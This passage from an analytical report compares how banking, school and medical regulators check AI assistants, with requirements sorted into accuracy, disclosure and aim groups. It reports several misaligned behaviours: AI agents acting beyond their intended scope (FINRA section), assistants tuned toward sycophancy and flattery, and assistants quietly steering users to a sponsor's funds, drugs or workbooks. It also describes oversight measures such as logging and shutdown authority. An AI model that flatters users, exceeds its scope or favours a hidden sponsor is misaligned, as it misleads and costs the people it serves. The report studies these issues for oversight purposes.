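The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others. Its withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says that the agency does not intend to issue a final rule and that any future rule would need a new proposal. The notice gives no specific objection to the withdrawn proposal. Nine days earlier, the new chair, Paul Atkins, had told Congress that the agency would consider how its rules overlap and how their burdens accumulate, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws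 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers, Investment Companies and Broker-Dealers*. The SEC does not appear to have proposed a replacement since.

### What regulators look for now

The SEC still checks for conflicts of interest under its older rules. Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that examiners will ask whether advisers' financial incentives make their advice less impartial, and how brokers weigh costs and available alternatives. An examiner asking those questions could find the in-house bonus, but only by thinking to check the search settings.

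The AI part of the priorities is less likely to lead there. For 2026, the SEC planned to check that advice from automated tools was consistent with firms' obligations, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *SEC 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025). The 2027 list puts more weight on how firms protect themselves against AI-enabled threats such as deepfakes, according to Hunter's *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026). The SEC is also bringing fewer cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts the total at 348 in the year to September, another decline, although the agency's enforcement leaders say they don't measure success by case counts.

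The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, published its latest oversight report on 7 December. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA is concerned that AI agents may act beyond their intended scope and compound their own errors. It suggests giving them narrow access to systems, keeping them away from trading and payments, logging their activity in detail, and making clear who can shut them down. The savings assistant only answers questions, so it could satisfy all of this and still put the bank's fund first. The logs would at least help an investigator if they recorded which passages the search returned and in what order.

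In the UK, the FCA has said it does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators' approach as "wait and see" and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI.

### Proving a breach

An investigator who suspected the savings assistant would need different evidence under each rule.

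| Rule | Would it cover the assistant's answer? | Evidence that would support a case |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation Best Interest | Yes, if a broker's answer amounts to a recommendation | Search logs in which the cheaper fund never reached the prompt, and no record that the firm compared costs |
| Adviser's fiduciary duty | Yes, if the saver is an advisory client | The bonus setting, alongside client disclosures that omit it |
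| Fair-lending law | No, because a fund is not credit | For a loan assistant: paired questions in which only a protected characteristic changes, and the suggested loan changes with it |
| UK Consumer Duty | Yes, for a UK firm, even without advice | Figures on what customers bought and paid, and board papers that ignore them |
| SEC's withdrawn proposal | It would have, even without a recommendation | Results with the bonus on and off, or the absence of any record that the firm had looked for conflicts |

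A perfect faithfulness score is no defence under any of these rules.

Inside the bank, there can also be two teams with neither taking responsibility. The model validators test whether the assistant finds relevant documents and reports them correctly. The in-house documents are relevant, so the assistant passes. If a validator notices that the bank's funds come first, they may assume that compliance staff approved this as a commercial decision, since compliance handles conflicts with customers.

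The compliance staff read the disclosures, check that every fund is on the approved list, review a sample of answers, and find nothing false. They may have no access to the search settings, or not know that such a setting exists, and they have a validation report showing that the search works. The product manager who added the bonus may see it as ordinary marketing, like putting the bank's own leaflets at the front of the rack.

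No survey shows how often this happens, but unclear responsibilities are common. In August, *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reported that few financial firms had adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI. A bank could close this gap by having compliance staff write the pass condition, for instance that a fund's ownership must not affect its place in the search results. Validators would then test that condition before launch and after every change to the search. One named executive would need to sign off on both parts, and that executive's bonus should not depend on sales of the bank's funds.

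## What do schools require of an AI assistant, and do the requirements track learning?

Few schools have anyone like a bank's model validators or compliance staff. Schools do most of their checking when they buy a product, and often no employee could test a language model, so they depend heavily on what the supplier tells them. The EDDS Institute, which audits educational technology, told Parliament's Education Committee that schools are therefore responsible for products they cannot independently verify.

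Between September and December 2025, the institute's auditors compared suppliers' claims about ten widely used platforms with how the platforms behaved. Several suppliers that handled children's data could not show a completed data protection impact assessment, the analysis of privacy risks that the law requires for high-risk uses. Some suppliers had convincing policies but few working safeguards, and others had sound technology but poor governance, so a school that judged a platform by its paperwork could have overrated or underrated it. Ten platforms is a small sample, and the institute runs an audit programme, so it has an interest in recommending audits.

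### What England asks of suppliers

England has the fullest set of requirements for AI products in schools. The Department for Education first published them in January 2025 as *Generative AI product safety expectations*, which described outcomes without prescribing how to reach them. An update on 19 January 2026 added four sections, on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation, which specify in much more detail how a product should behave.

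The Department for Education expects a supplier to first state what its product is for, including the subject, the age of the learners, and whether it suits pupils with special educational needs. The supplier also picks use cases from a list, such as marking work or acting as a personal tutor, and reviews the statement whenever it adds a feature. It must not exaggerate what the product can do, and it needs "robust and transparent evidence" for any claims. The department doesn't define robust evidence, so a supplier could offer a survey of satisfied teachers as proof that its assistant improves pupils' algebra, and a school would need to know enough about research to object.

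The other general requirements mostly concern safety:

- **Filtering:** The product must block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in other languages, in images and on pupils' own phones. The law firm Stone King points out in *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards* that suppliers now have to build the filter in, where they could once rely on an add-on.
- **Monitoring:** The product records what pupils type and what it replies, and alerts staff when a pupil looks for harmful material or reveals something that suggests they are at risk.
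- **Testing:** The supplier tries the product with a realistic range of users, including children if the product is for them, and tests every new version or model before release.

The testing requirement applies when a supplier switches to a developer's next language model, but the department sets no number of tests, pass mark or minimum accuracy. It expects a product to "consistently perform as intended" and leaves the supplier to define the intended performance.

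### Hints before answers

The part on cognitive development deals with cognitive offloading, in which a learner lets the system do the thinking that the task was meant to exercise. Bridget Phillipson, who announced the update as education secretary, explained the reasoning in *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*. She said that pupils learn when they make a genuine effort to answer a question before they get help.

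The department therefore expects products not to give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. If a pupil pastes in 3x + 7 = 22, the assistant should first ask what the pupil has tried, or what they could subtract from both sides. It can then give a fuller hint, but it should show the whole solution, x = 5, only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. Switching to a mode that gives answers freely, such as a research aid, should take some extra effort or require a teacher's approval. The department allows exceptions in specific cases, such as when a pupil is reviewing earlier work.

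An assistant that followed these rules would not have given the pupil in the homework case a solution to copy. But the rules create a problem for assistants that cite their sources. If the corpus includes the textbook's worked solutions, a link to the relevant page could reveal the answer the assistant withheld. The supplier would have to hide those pages from the pupil until they had attempted the problem.

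A genuine attempt is also hard to define. A pupil can type "x = 2" and wait for the solution. If the assistant requires more, a pupil who doesn't know how to start may get stuck. In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found in experiments on algebra teaching that beginners often learn more efficiently by studying worked examples than by solving the same problems themselves. A default against complete worked examples could therefore hold back the pupils who need them most, unless teachers provide the examples or suppliers use the exceptions generously.

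Products should also report offloading to teachers. The department lists signs of it, such as clicking a button to reveal the solution, pasting text into an answer box, accepting a suggestion that fills in most of the answer, and choosing an option like "complete this for me". Teachers should see both how often pupils make such requests and how much offloading the product allowed. Suppose a pupil works on 20 problems, asks for the full answer to 8 and gets it for 1. The pupil requested full answers for 40% of the problems, but the product gave them for only 5%.

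Both figures can mislead. A pupil who pastes in a paragraph they wrote in a word processor looks the same as one who pastes in a paragraph from another chatbot. A pupil whose requests fall to zero may have started thinking for themselves, or may be getting answers from a different assistant at home.

The department also wants suppliers to publish a child-development impact plan that sets out how they expect the design to affect learners, how they will measure the results, and when they will review them. This plan is the closest the standards come to a check on whether pupils learn. But suppliers choose the measure, and they could count completed lessons instead of testing pupils without the assistant.

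### Personality, time limits and distress

In the part on emotional and social development, the department says the assistant should not imply that it has feelings, consciousness or an identity, and should avoid sentences that begin "I think". The department suggests wording such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". Names, faces and characters are acceptable only in short exercises that need them, such as role play in a language lesson. A maths assistant with a name and a friendly face would therefore fail to meet the department's expectations even if all its answers were correct. Phillipson said that human-like AI can encourage unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure in children.

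The assistant should also remind pupils that it cannot replace real relationships, for instance by suggesting that they ask a classmate. It should avoid phrases such as "You can trust me" and should not try to draw out personal feelings. Products need default time limits, although the department doesn't specify how long they should be. When a pupil reaches a hard limit, the session ends, and only a teacher or administrator can reset it. A teacher who overrides the limit has to record why.

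Under the mental health requirements, the assistant should look for signs of distress, including mentions of self-harm, a sudden increase in requests for help, spikes in use at night, and repeated refusals to end a session. Depending on the severity, it should point the pupil to support or alert the staff member in charge of safeguarding. Its replies should always direct the pupil to human help.

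Such alerts can create a lot of work. Suppose 10 pupils in a school of 1,000 are in real distress in a given week. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others would produce 9 correct alerts and about 20 false ones. Staff would have to follow up 29 pupils to help 9, and would still miss one. That may well be worth doing, but a supplier that reported only the 90% would give the school little idea of the work involved.

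### Flattery, upgrades and advertising

The requirements on manipulation, unlike the other three new parts, apply to products for teachers as well as pupils. They forbid flattery, and the department gives "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" as an example. They also rule out unjustified confidence, pressure to keep up with classmates, and guilt or fear as motivation. Small rewards such as a completion badge are acceptable if they are transparent and have an educational purpose.

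A second group of rules concerns the supplier's commercial interests. Products should not prolong use to increase engagement or revenue, steer users towards paid options through biased wording or layout, or blend teaching with advertisements. If a free maths assistant ended each hint with an offer of better hints for £5 a month, it would break these rules even if every hint was excellent. The rules may not cover a hidden search setting, like the one that ranked the bank's own funds first, because it changes the choice of sources rather than the wording or layout. But the department says its list is not exhaustive, so a school could argue that such a setting is covered.

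A school can test for some of this without access to the software's internals. A teacher could submit the same weak essay twice, once with a note that the pupil is proud of it, and compare the praise. They could also try to end a session and see whether the assistant starts asking more questions. These checks would take an afternoon, but the school would have to repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model.

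### Who checks

The standards are non-statutory, as Chantler-Hicks notes in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*. They overlap with data protection and equality law, and with a statutory duty to provide appropriate filtering and monitoring, which English schools have had since 2016, according to Powell's *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*. But no law requires an assistant to give hints before answers, and no public body currently approves products against the standards. In April, the minister Olivia Bailey told Parliament that the department "continues to encourage" the industry to comply (*Primary Education*, 2026).

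Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public influence over data and AI, suspects that many products in schools do not yet comply. He argues in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that the expectations should not be radical, but that suppliers build on language models tuned for quick answers and sycophancy and have to work against that tuning. He also doubts whether anyone can turn the expectations into workable tests. Researchers at Oxford have asked for examples to help with this, and AIEOU's *Call for Submissions* invites edge cases that are difficult to interpret.

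The government plans to certify ed tech products. Ministers announced the idea in October, with few details and no decision on whether companies would have to take part (Kenney, 2026, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*). A consultation followed on 10 November. The Department for Education would run the scheme itself and might legally require companies to take part if too few joined (Lucas, 2026, *Ed tech certification scheme*). Before the plan, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had reported recurring gaps in suppliers' compliance. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools and would require companies to design products to minimise emotional or developmental harm.

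Certification would spare schools work that most of them cannot do well. But it would focus on whether products meet the safety requirements, so a certified tutor might be safe without helping students learn. The department is looking at learning separately through its EdTech Testbeds programme, which will try products in schools and colleges and evaluate their effect on workload, inclusion and learner outcomes (Smith's answer to Parliament, *Schools* (2026)).

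Government statements about assistants also conflict. A week after the consultation opened, the education minister Paul Waugh was asked about the potential harm of AI chatbots and said they should not be used in schools (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). But the department's own list of use cases includes chatbots that tutor pupils.

### The cost of monitoring pupils

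To comply with the standards, a product has to collect a lot of information about children. It records their prompts, how long they spend on it, how often they try to avoid thinking, and whether they share personal or emotional matters. The department tries to limit the intrusion by telling suppliers to store only the data they need, restrict who can see it, and use it for nothing else. It also wants reports on emotional engagement to leave out what the pupil wrote.

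Some of the platforms the EDDS Institute audited continuously gathered detailed data on children's behaviour and development, which their AI features then summarised or interpreted. In several cases, the auditors could not verify that the data were necessary for the stated educational purpose. The institute warns that such records can lead staff to categorise a child too early, and that removing names offers limited protection when the remaining data are detailed enough to identify a pupil.

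Offloading reports carry this risk too. A pupil who asks for full answers during a bad month could get a reputation for laziness that follows them into the next school year. The department could reduce the risk by setting a date for deleting the reports. But some monitoring is hard to avoid, because a teacher with 30 pupils cannot read every conversation and would otherwise not know how the pupils were using the assistant.

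### How schools buy in the United States

Most American school districts start with privacy. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a school may share pupils' records with a supplier without asking parents if the supplier does work that school staff would otherwise do and remains under the school's direct control. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts how online services collect data from children under 13. Many states add their own rules. California, for example, bans suppliers from using data from pupils' schoolwork to target advertising at them. These laws limit how suppliers use pupils' data but do not address whether an assistant writes pupils' essays for them.

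Federal law does address learning in one respect. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 sorts the evidence for educational programmes into four tiers:

1. Strong evidence comes from at least one well-designed and well-implemented experiment.
2. Moderate evidence comes from a study that compares similar groups without random assignment.
3. Promising evidence comes from a correlation, with statistical controls for differences between pupils.
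4. The lowest tier needs only a research-based reason to expect the programme to work, along with efforts to study its effects.

For the top three tiers, the study has to find a statistically significant benefit. Schools need evidence at one of these levels to spend certain federal funds meant for struggling schools, but they can buy an assistant with other money without any evidence. The ratings also apply to the study, not the product's current version, so a supplier could present a good experiment on last year's model as evidence for an assistant that now behaves differently.

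Districts fill some of the gaps with checklists. The Consortium for School Networking and the Council of the Great City Schools published one for generative AI in 2023, which mainly helps a district judge its own readiness in areas such as leadership, data, security and legal risk. Districts can also ask for a voluntary certificate in their contracts, though a supplier that would fail need not apply. Digital Promise's *A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement* (2025) describes a certificate for responsibly designed AI, which the non-profit developed with 39 district leaders, school staff, technologists and researchers.

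### One assessment for Australia and New Zealand

Education authorities in Australia and New Zealand share an assessment called Safer Technologies for Schools (ST4S), which reduces the need for each school to ask suppliers the same questions. Education Services Australia, a company owned by the Australian education ministers, runs the assessment. A supplier answers detailed questions about security, privacy, online safety and how its product exchanges data with other systems, and assessors review its evidence. The education authorities then receive a report on the remaining risks.

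Trained assessors are likely to find faults that a head teacher would miss. But ST4S doesn't assess whether a product is good for teaching. Australia covers that in a separate 2023 framework for generative AI, which asks schools to use the tools in ways that support critical thinking and creativity. An assistant that solves every equation on request could therefore pass ST4S, and teachers would have to stop pupils from misusing it.

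### What Los Angeles missed

On 20 March 2024, the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, launched a chatbot called Ed, which used district records to help pupils and parents with grades, attendance and assignments. The district had agreed to pay the start-up AllHere up to $6 million for it. By mid-June, AllHere had put most of its staff on unpaid leave, its chief executive had left, and the district had switched the chatbot off after paying about $3 million.

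Chris Whiteley, a former senior engineer at AllHere, told the news outlet The 74 that the chatbot had sent pupils' personal information to outside companies that did not need it, and had processed requests on overseas servers, against the district's rules. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors, alleging that the company had claimed about $3.7 million in revenue for 2020 when the true figure was about $11,000.

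The district could have found the company's financial weakness by examining its accounts. The 2011 bank guidance effectively required this check, because it called for banks to plan for a supplier going out of business. If Whiteley's account is right, the district could have found the data problem by inspecting where requests went instead of relying on the contract. England's standards cover the data but not the supplier's finances. Nobody learned whether Ed helped pupils, because it lasted less than three months.

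### Do hints protect learning?

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence for the English approach. It reports an experiment run in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a test without any help. During practice, one group used only their books and notes. A second also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version of the same model instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

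| | Practice score compared with books and notes | Score on the later test, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils did better work while they had the plain chatbot, but using it left them worse off once they no longer had it. Anyone who judged it by the practice scores would have recommended it. The version with hints avoided this harm, but its users did no better on the test than pupils who had used their books.

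The hints alone may not explain the difference, because the researchers also gave the hint version the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes. The plain version had neither and gave a correct answer only about half the time, so some of the harm may have come from its errors. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated analysis of trials in mathematics, combines 24 effects from the two versions and gets an average close to zero (0.03 standard deviations). A school that saw only the average would miss the most useful finding, that the design of the assistant matters.

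The model is also more than three years old. A current model rarely gets school algebra wrong, so pupils would now see fewer errors. They could also copy a correct solution almost every time, which could make offloading more tempting. More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined logs from ALEKS, a maths platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, and concluded that generative AI had reduced the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. This was not an experiment, so other changes may explain part of the decline, and four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill.

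### Two trials from 2026

Two newer randomised trials measured the effect of schools giving pupils an AI tutor. Their results are in standard deviations, which express an effect relative to the spread of pupils' scores.

In Sierra Leone, Google and the non-profit Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a Gemini feature meant to build understanding before giving answers. They randomly assigned 24 maths classrooms to use it in half of their lessons for eight weeks and 24 to continue as usual. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team) reports a gain of 0.258 standard deviations across all pupils in the Gemini classrooms, however much they used it. That would move a pupil in the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is uncertain because there were only 48 classrooms, and the reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49.

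The assistant's behavior largely matched what the English standards call for. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Pupils' requests for solutions fell from 25% of their questions in the first week to 10% in the last. Google puts the gain at 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That implies a typical year there adds only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations, so the same effect would equal fewer years of progress in a school system where pupils advance faster.

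The trial compared Gemini lessons with ordinary lessons, so it doesn't show whether the guiding questions caused the gain. Teachers planned the Gemini lessons and led the discussions, and pupils worked on computers, often in pairs, any of which could have helped. Pupils who started with stronger maths gained the most. Google was also testing its own product. It registered the trial's plan in advance, which limits its freedom to pick favourable results, but the data are not available to other researchers, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments.

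The Tennessee trial, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), was independent of the supplier. It studied low-performing pupils in 18 middle schools over two school years. Randomly assigned pupils used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial maths sessions. The researchers had the tutor set to coach pupils rather than give answers. The pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as pupils gain from Khan Academy without AI.

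Most pupils hardly used the tutor. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Their messages were mostly bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low therefore see engagement as the main obstacle. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises the estimated gain for a full year of active use, 0.14 standard deviations (*What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). That estimate is useful to a school that can get its pupils to use the tutor actively, but the smaller estimate is a better guide to what an average school would gain by buying it.

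One press account of the study, summarised by its publisher EdWorkingPapers, says pupils largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers. If that is the reason for the low use, England's central rule on cognitive development may drive the pupils most inclined to offload their thinking to an assistant that lets them. The trial cannot confirm this, because no group had a version of Khanmigo that gave answers. Pupils also ignore AI tutors for other reasons. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the younger pupils whom researchers assigned to use an AI reading platform on their own never opened it, despite having time set aside for it. Adding a person to encourage them raised weekly use by only one to four minutes.

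| Trial | Students | What the researchers compared | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, June | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | Teacher-led lessons with Gemini, or ordinary lessons | +0.26 on a maths test |
| Tennessee, August | Low-performing pupils in 18 middle schools | Assignment to Khan Academy with Khanmigo | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in maths |

Both trials used tutors that held back answers, but pupils in Sierra Leone made a clear gain, while in Tennessee the tutor added little or nothing to the software around it. The tutors alone may not explain this difference, because the pupils and the amount of teaching also differed. Neither trial isolates the effect of any feature that the English standards demand. Neither compared the same tutor with and without time limits, a human-like personality or reports on offloading.

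### Testing one rule at a time

A few smaller experiments come closer to testing a single rule, and they don't all support the department. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested something like the rule that learners should make an effort first. They randomly assigned 334 German university students to prepare for an economics exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor they could open only after an initial period of reading, or with the tutor available throughout. Students with unrestricted access scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first. The finding may not carry over to schools, because the tutor used GPT-4 and university students with an exam to pass may control their own use better than a twelve-year-old with homework, but it counts against treating "effort first" as a settled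 principle.

Other researchers have tried guiding the student instead of restricting the tool. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews two such experiments with different results. In one, by Hou and colleagues, guided use of AI raised scores on a later unassisted test by 0.86 standard deviations, while unguided use had almost no effect (0.09). In the other, Franco and colleagues gave 572 students at the University of Nottingham a short lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. One group could use ChatGPT freely, and another also got brief written advice on using it to learn. Neither group differed from students who had only a web browser. A page of advice is a much weaker intervention than a tutor that withholds the answer, and 20 minutes may be too short for either to have an effect.

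A supplier could settle the question for its own product by giving pupils the same assistant with one setting changed. Half would get the full solution on request, and half would have to make an attempt first. All of them would later take the same test without the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about:

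2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 pupils

That makes about 3,100 pupils in total. If the supplier had to assign whole classes of 25, the total would rise because pupils in the same class tend to get similar results. With a typical correlation of 0.15 between classmates, it would rise by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6, to about 14,400 pupils in nearly 580 classes. The smaller trial is possible because software can apply a different setting to each pupil, although classmates might share answers.

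Trials on this scale are practical. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes one with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in one Tennessee county. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to maths software with or without AI support, separately varied whether they had to master each step before moving on, and tested them a week later. The Department for Education could ask suppliers to include the same kind of comparison in the impact plans they are already supposed to publish. It would need to specify a test that pupils take without the assistant, because practice scores would have favoured the plain chatbot in Turkey.

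## Which requirements address misaligned values, and which only accuracy?

A school supplier that withholds full solutions and a device maker that proves a low error rate have each met a requirement, but the requirements guard against different failures. To tell such requirements apart, imagine an assistant that meets one perfectly, and ask whether it could still pursue an aim that its users, or the people it affects, would be entitled to reject. The answer sorts requirements into three groups:

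- An accuracy requirement leaves the wrong aim both possible and hidden. An assistant with perfect faithfulness can draw every answer from a sponsor's documents.
- A disclosure requirement leaves the wrong aim possible but gives somebody the means to notice it. If a label names the drug maker that paid for an assistant, the answers stay the same, but a hospital pharmacist knows what to look for.
- An aim requirement forbids a particular wrong aim or measures its effects. An assistant that withholds the solution until the pupil has tried the problem cannot do the pupil's homework on request, although it could still flatter the pupil.

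In practice, few suppliers comply perfectly, so a requirement's effect also depends on its legal force and on who checks it.

| Sector | Requirement | Group | Legal force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Evidence that a device is safe and effective for its stated use | Accuracy | Binding for devices, with exemptions | FDA, before sale |
| Medicine | Tests on the hospital's own patients | Accuracy | Voluntary | Hospital |
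| Medicine | Clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation | Disclosure | Condition for staying outside device law | Vendor |
| Medicine | Label naming the tool's funder | Disclosure | Binding on certified record systems; ends on 28 December 2026, at least for predictive tools | ONC, through certification |
| Medicine | No discrimination through decision-support tools | Aim | Binding on hospitals with federal funding | Hospital |
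| Banking | Validation that a model performs as expected | Accuracy | Guidance that excludes generative AI | Bank's validators |
| Banking | Clear statement of a model's purpose | Disclosure | Guidance that excludes generative AI | Bank's validators |
| Banking | Advisers eliminate or disclose conflicts of interest | Disclosure | Binding | SEC |
| Banking | Brokers do not put their own interest first | Aim | Binding when they make a recommendation | SEC and FINRA |
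| Banking | UK firms act to deliver good outcomes for customers | Aim | Binding | Firm's board and the FCA |
| Schools | Product consistently performs as intended | Accuracy | Guidance in England | Supplier |
| Schools | Stated purpose, with evidence for claims | Disclosure | Guidance in England | Supplier, then school |
| Schools | No full solutions by default | Aim | Guidance in England | Supplier |
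| Schools | No flattery, biased steering to paid options or blended advertising | Aim | Guidance in England | Supplier |
| Schools | Study showing that pupils benefit | Aim | Condition of some US federal funds | School district |

Medicine, banking and schools each have at least one requirement that addresses misaligned values, but medicine's covers only discrimination. Banking has the strongest requirements, though they are in conduct rules, and a bank's model validators may never test a system against those. The requirements for England's schools are the most detailed but are not legally binding.

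The first row is the only one where an outside body, the FDA, examines the assistant itself before anyone may rely on it, and the FDA looks for errors. In English schools, suppliers mostly check themselves. Nine days after the January update to England's standards, Teachmate (2026), which makes an AI platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each one. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the Department for Education develop the standards, so they knew them well. The declaration may well be right, but schools have to rely on the company's own account.

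### Three hard cases

The FDA's condition on omitted information could belong in either the accuracy group or the aim group, depending on what has to be complete. The FDA uses this condition twice. In the criterion on medical information, it describes individual sources, so each of the six favourable painkiller trials would pass.

Under the criterion on independent review, the agency wants recommendations to be based on "inputs that do not omit material information". If those inputs include the studies behind a recommendation, the one-sided corpus does not meet this condition, which would then limit how far a vendor can serve a sponsor's interests. But a vendor could argue that "inputs" means facts about the patient, such as a kidney test result, because the agency also uses the word that way.

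"Fit for purpose" is ambiguous because the bank chooses the purpose. The Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators advise banks to assess whether vendors' models are accurate, remain fit for purpose and continue to be reliable. Fitness is listed separately from accuracy, so it presumably means something more. If a bank writes that its savings assistant should help customers find the cheapest suitable fund, an assistant that favours the fund that charges 1.5% is unfit, and the phrase works as a requirement on the assistant's aims. But the same assistant is fit if the bank writes that it should explain the funds in the bank's range.

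Subgroup tests, which compare a system's results for different groups of people, can also detect either inaccuracy or misaligned values. The health-risk software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would probably have passed a subgroup test of its cost predictions, but only a comparison of patients' health exposed the bias.

A bank could be misled in the same way. Suppose its savings assistant answers 95% of questions correctly in both English and Spanish, but the funds it recommends in English charge an average of 0.6%, while those it recommends in Spanish charge 1.2%. Comparing charges would reveal this problem, which comparing accuracy would miss. Neither comparison would reveal an assistant that steered everyone to a fund that charges 1.5%.

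### One tilted corpus in three sectors

Suppose a vendor sells assistants to a hospital, a bank and a school. In each case, another company secretly pays the vendor to load its documents and leave out its rivals'. A drug maker keeps out the evidence for an equally good, cheaper blood thinner, a fund manager keeps out a rival fund with a 0.2% fee, and a publisher keeps out free worksheets that cover the same algebra as its £12 workbook. The remaining documents are accurate, and they support every sentence the assistants write.

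In the hospital's case, the vendor that took the money also has the first chance to catch the fault, when it judges whether its software meets the four device criteria. It can conclude that the documents qualify because they are peer-reviewed. An honest account of how it selected the studies, like the one in the FDA's chemotherapy example, would expose the payment. But the FDA only recommends such disclosures, and it does not review software that a vendor has judged exempt.

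The hospital's buyers have the next chance to catch the problem. If the assistant came with the record system, they could look up its funder on the label, although the vendor might argue that paying for documents is not funding the tool. Once the label requirement ends, they will have to ask the vendor. Every answer will pass a pharmacist's check against its citations, but a pharmacist who compares the answers with a national guideline from outside the corpus will notice the missing drug.

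Once the assistant is in use, a doctor who opens the sources will find that they support the answer. Nobody will file an incident report, because no patient was injured. That leaves prosecutors, who could use anti-kickback law as they did against Practice Fusion, but only if they learn of the payment.

The 2026 guidance does not cover this assistant, but the bank could still choose to validate it and catch the fault before launch. A validator who compared the corpus with the bank's full product list would see that the corpus has no document on the 0.2% fund. If the validator tested only the answers, the assistant would pass and go to the compliance staff, who look mainly for the bank's own conflicts of interest. They might find nothing to disclose, because the money went to the vendor.

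A US broker would still have a duty to consider reasonably available alternatives, and an SEC examiner who asked how the assistant compared costs would find that it could not have. In the UK, the evidence would be in the bank's figures on what customers pay, which the board must review at least once a year. The board would notice the problem only if someone had compared those charges with the price of the missing fund, and by then customers would have been overpaying for months.

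The school would probably never catch the fault. The Department for Education expects products not to deceive or mislead users, or to mix teaching with promotional content. An assistant that keeps recommending the publisher's workbook arguably does both. But the supplier assesses its own product, and here it took the payment. A teacher who tries the assistant before the school buys it will see correct algebra. Later reports to teachers cover offloading, emotional engagement and time spent, but not the choice of sources. A suspicious teacher could use the formal complaints procedure that the department expects, but the complaint would probably go to the supplier.

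An American school district would do no better. Its privacy checks do not cover the corpus, and a trial might show that pupils learn as much from the workbook as from the free worksheets. The harm is to the school's or the family's budget, which nobody measures.

The checks that work in these cases all use information the vendor did not supply, such as a national guideline, a full product list or the price of a rival fund.

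### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers all three sectors with one law. It has requirements in all three groups, but its clearest aim requirement, a ban on harmful manipulation, applies only in serious cases. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets these conditions:

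1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, somebody takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on manipulation applies only if all its conditions are met, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company can still break the ban without intending to manipulate anyone, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. A related ban, with the same threshold of significant harm, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

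The saver has the best case of the three people the tilted corpus affects. The saver chose a fund they would otherwise have avoided and could be about $5,600 poorer after twenty years. A court would still have to decide whether leaving out a document is a deceptive technique and whether the loss is significant. The patient received a drug that the guideline recommends, and the pupil's family lost £12, so neither case looks promising. The companion ban better fits the experiment in which chatbots promoted payday loans to users in financial distress.

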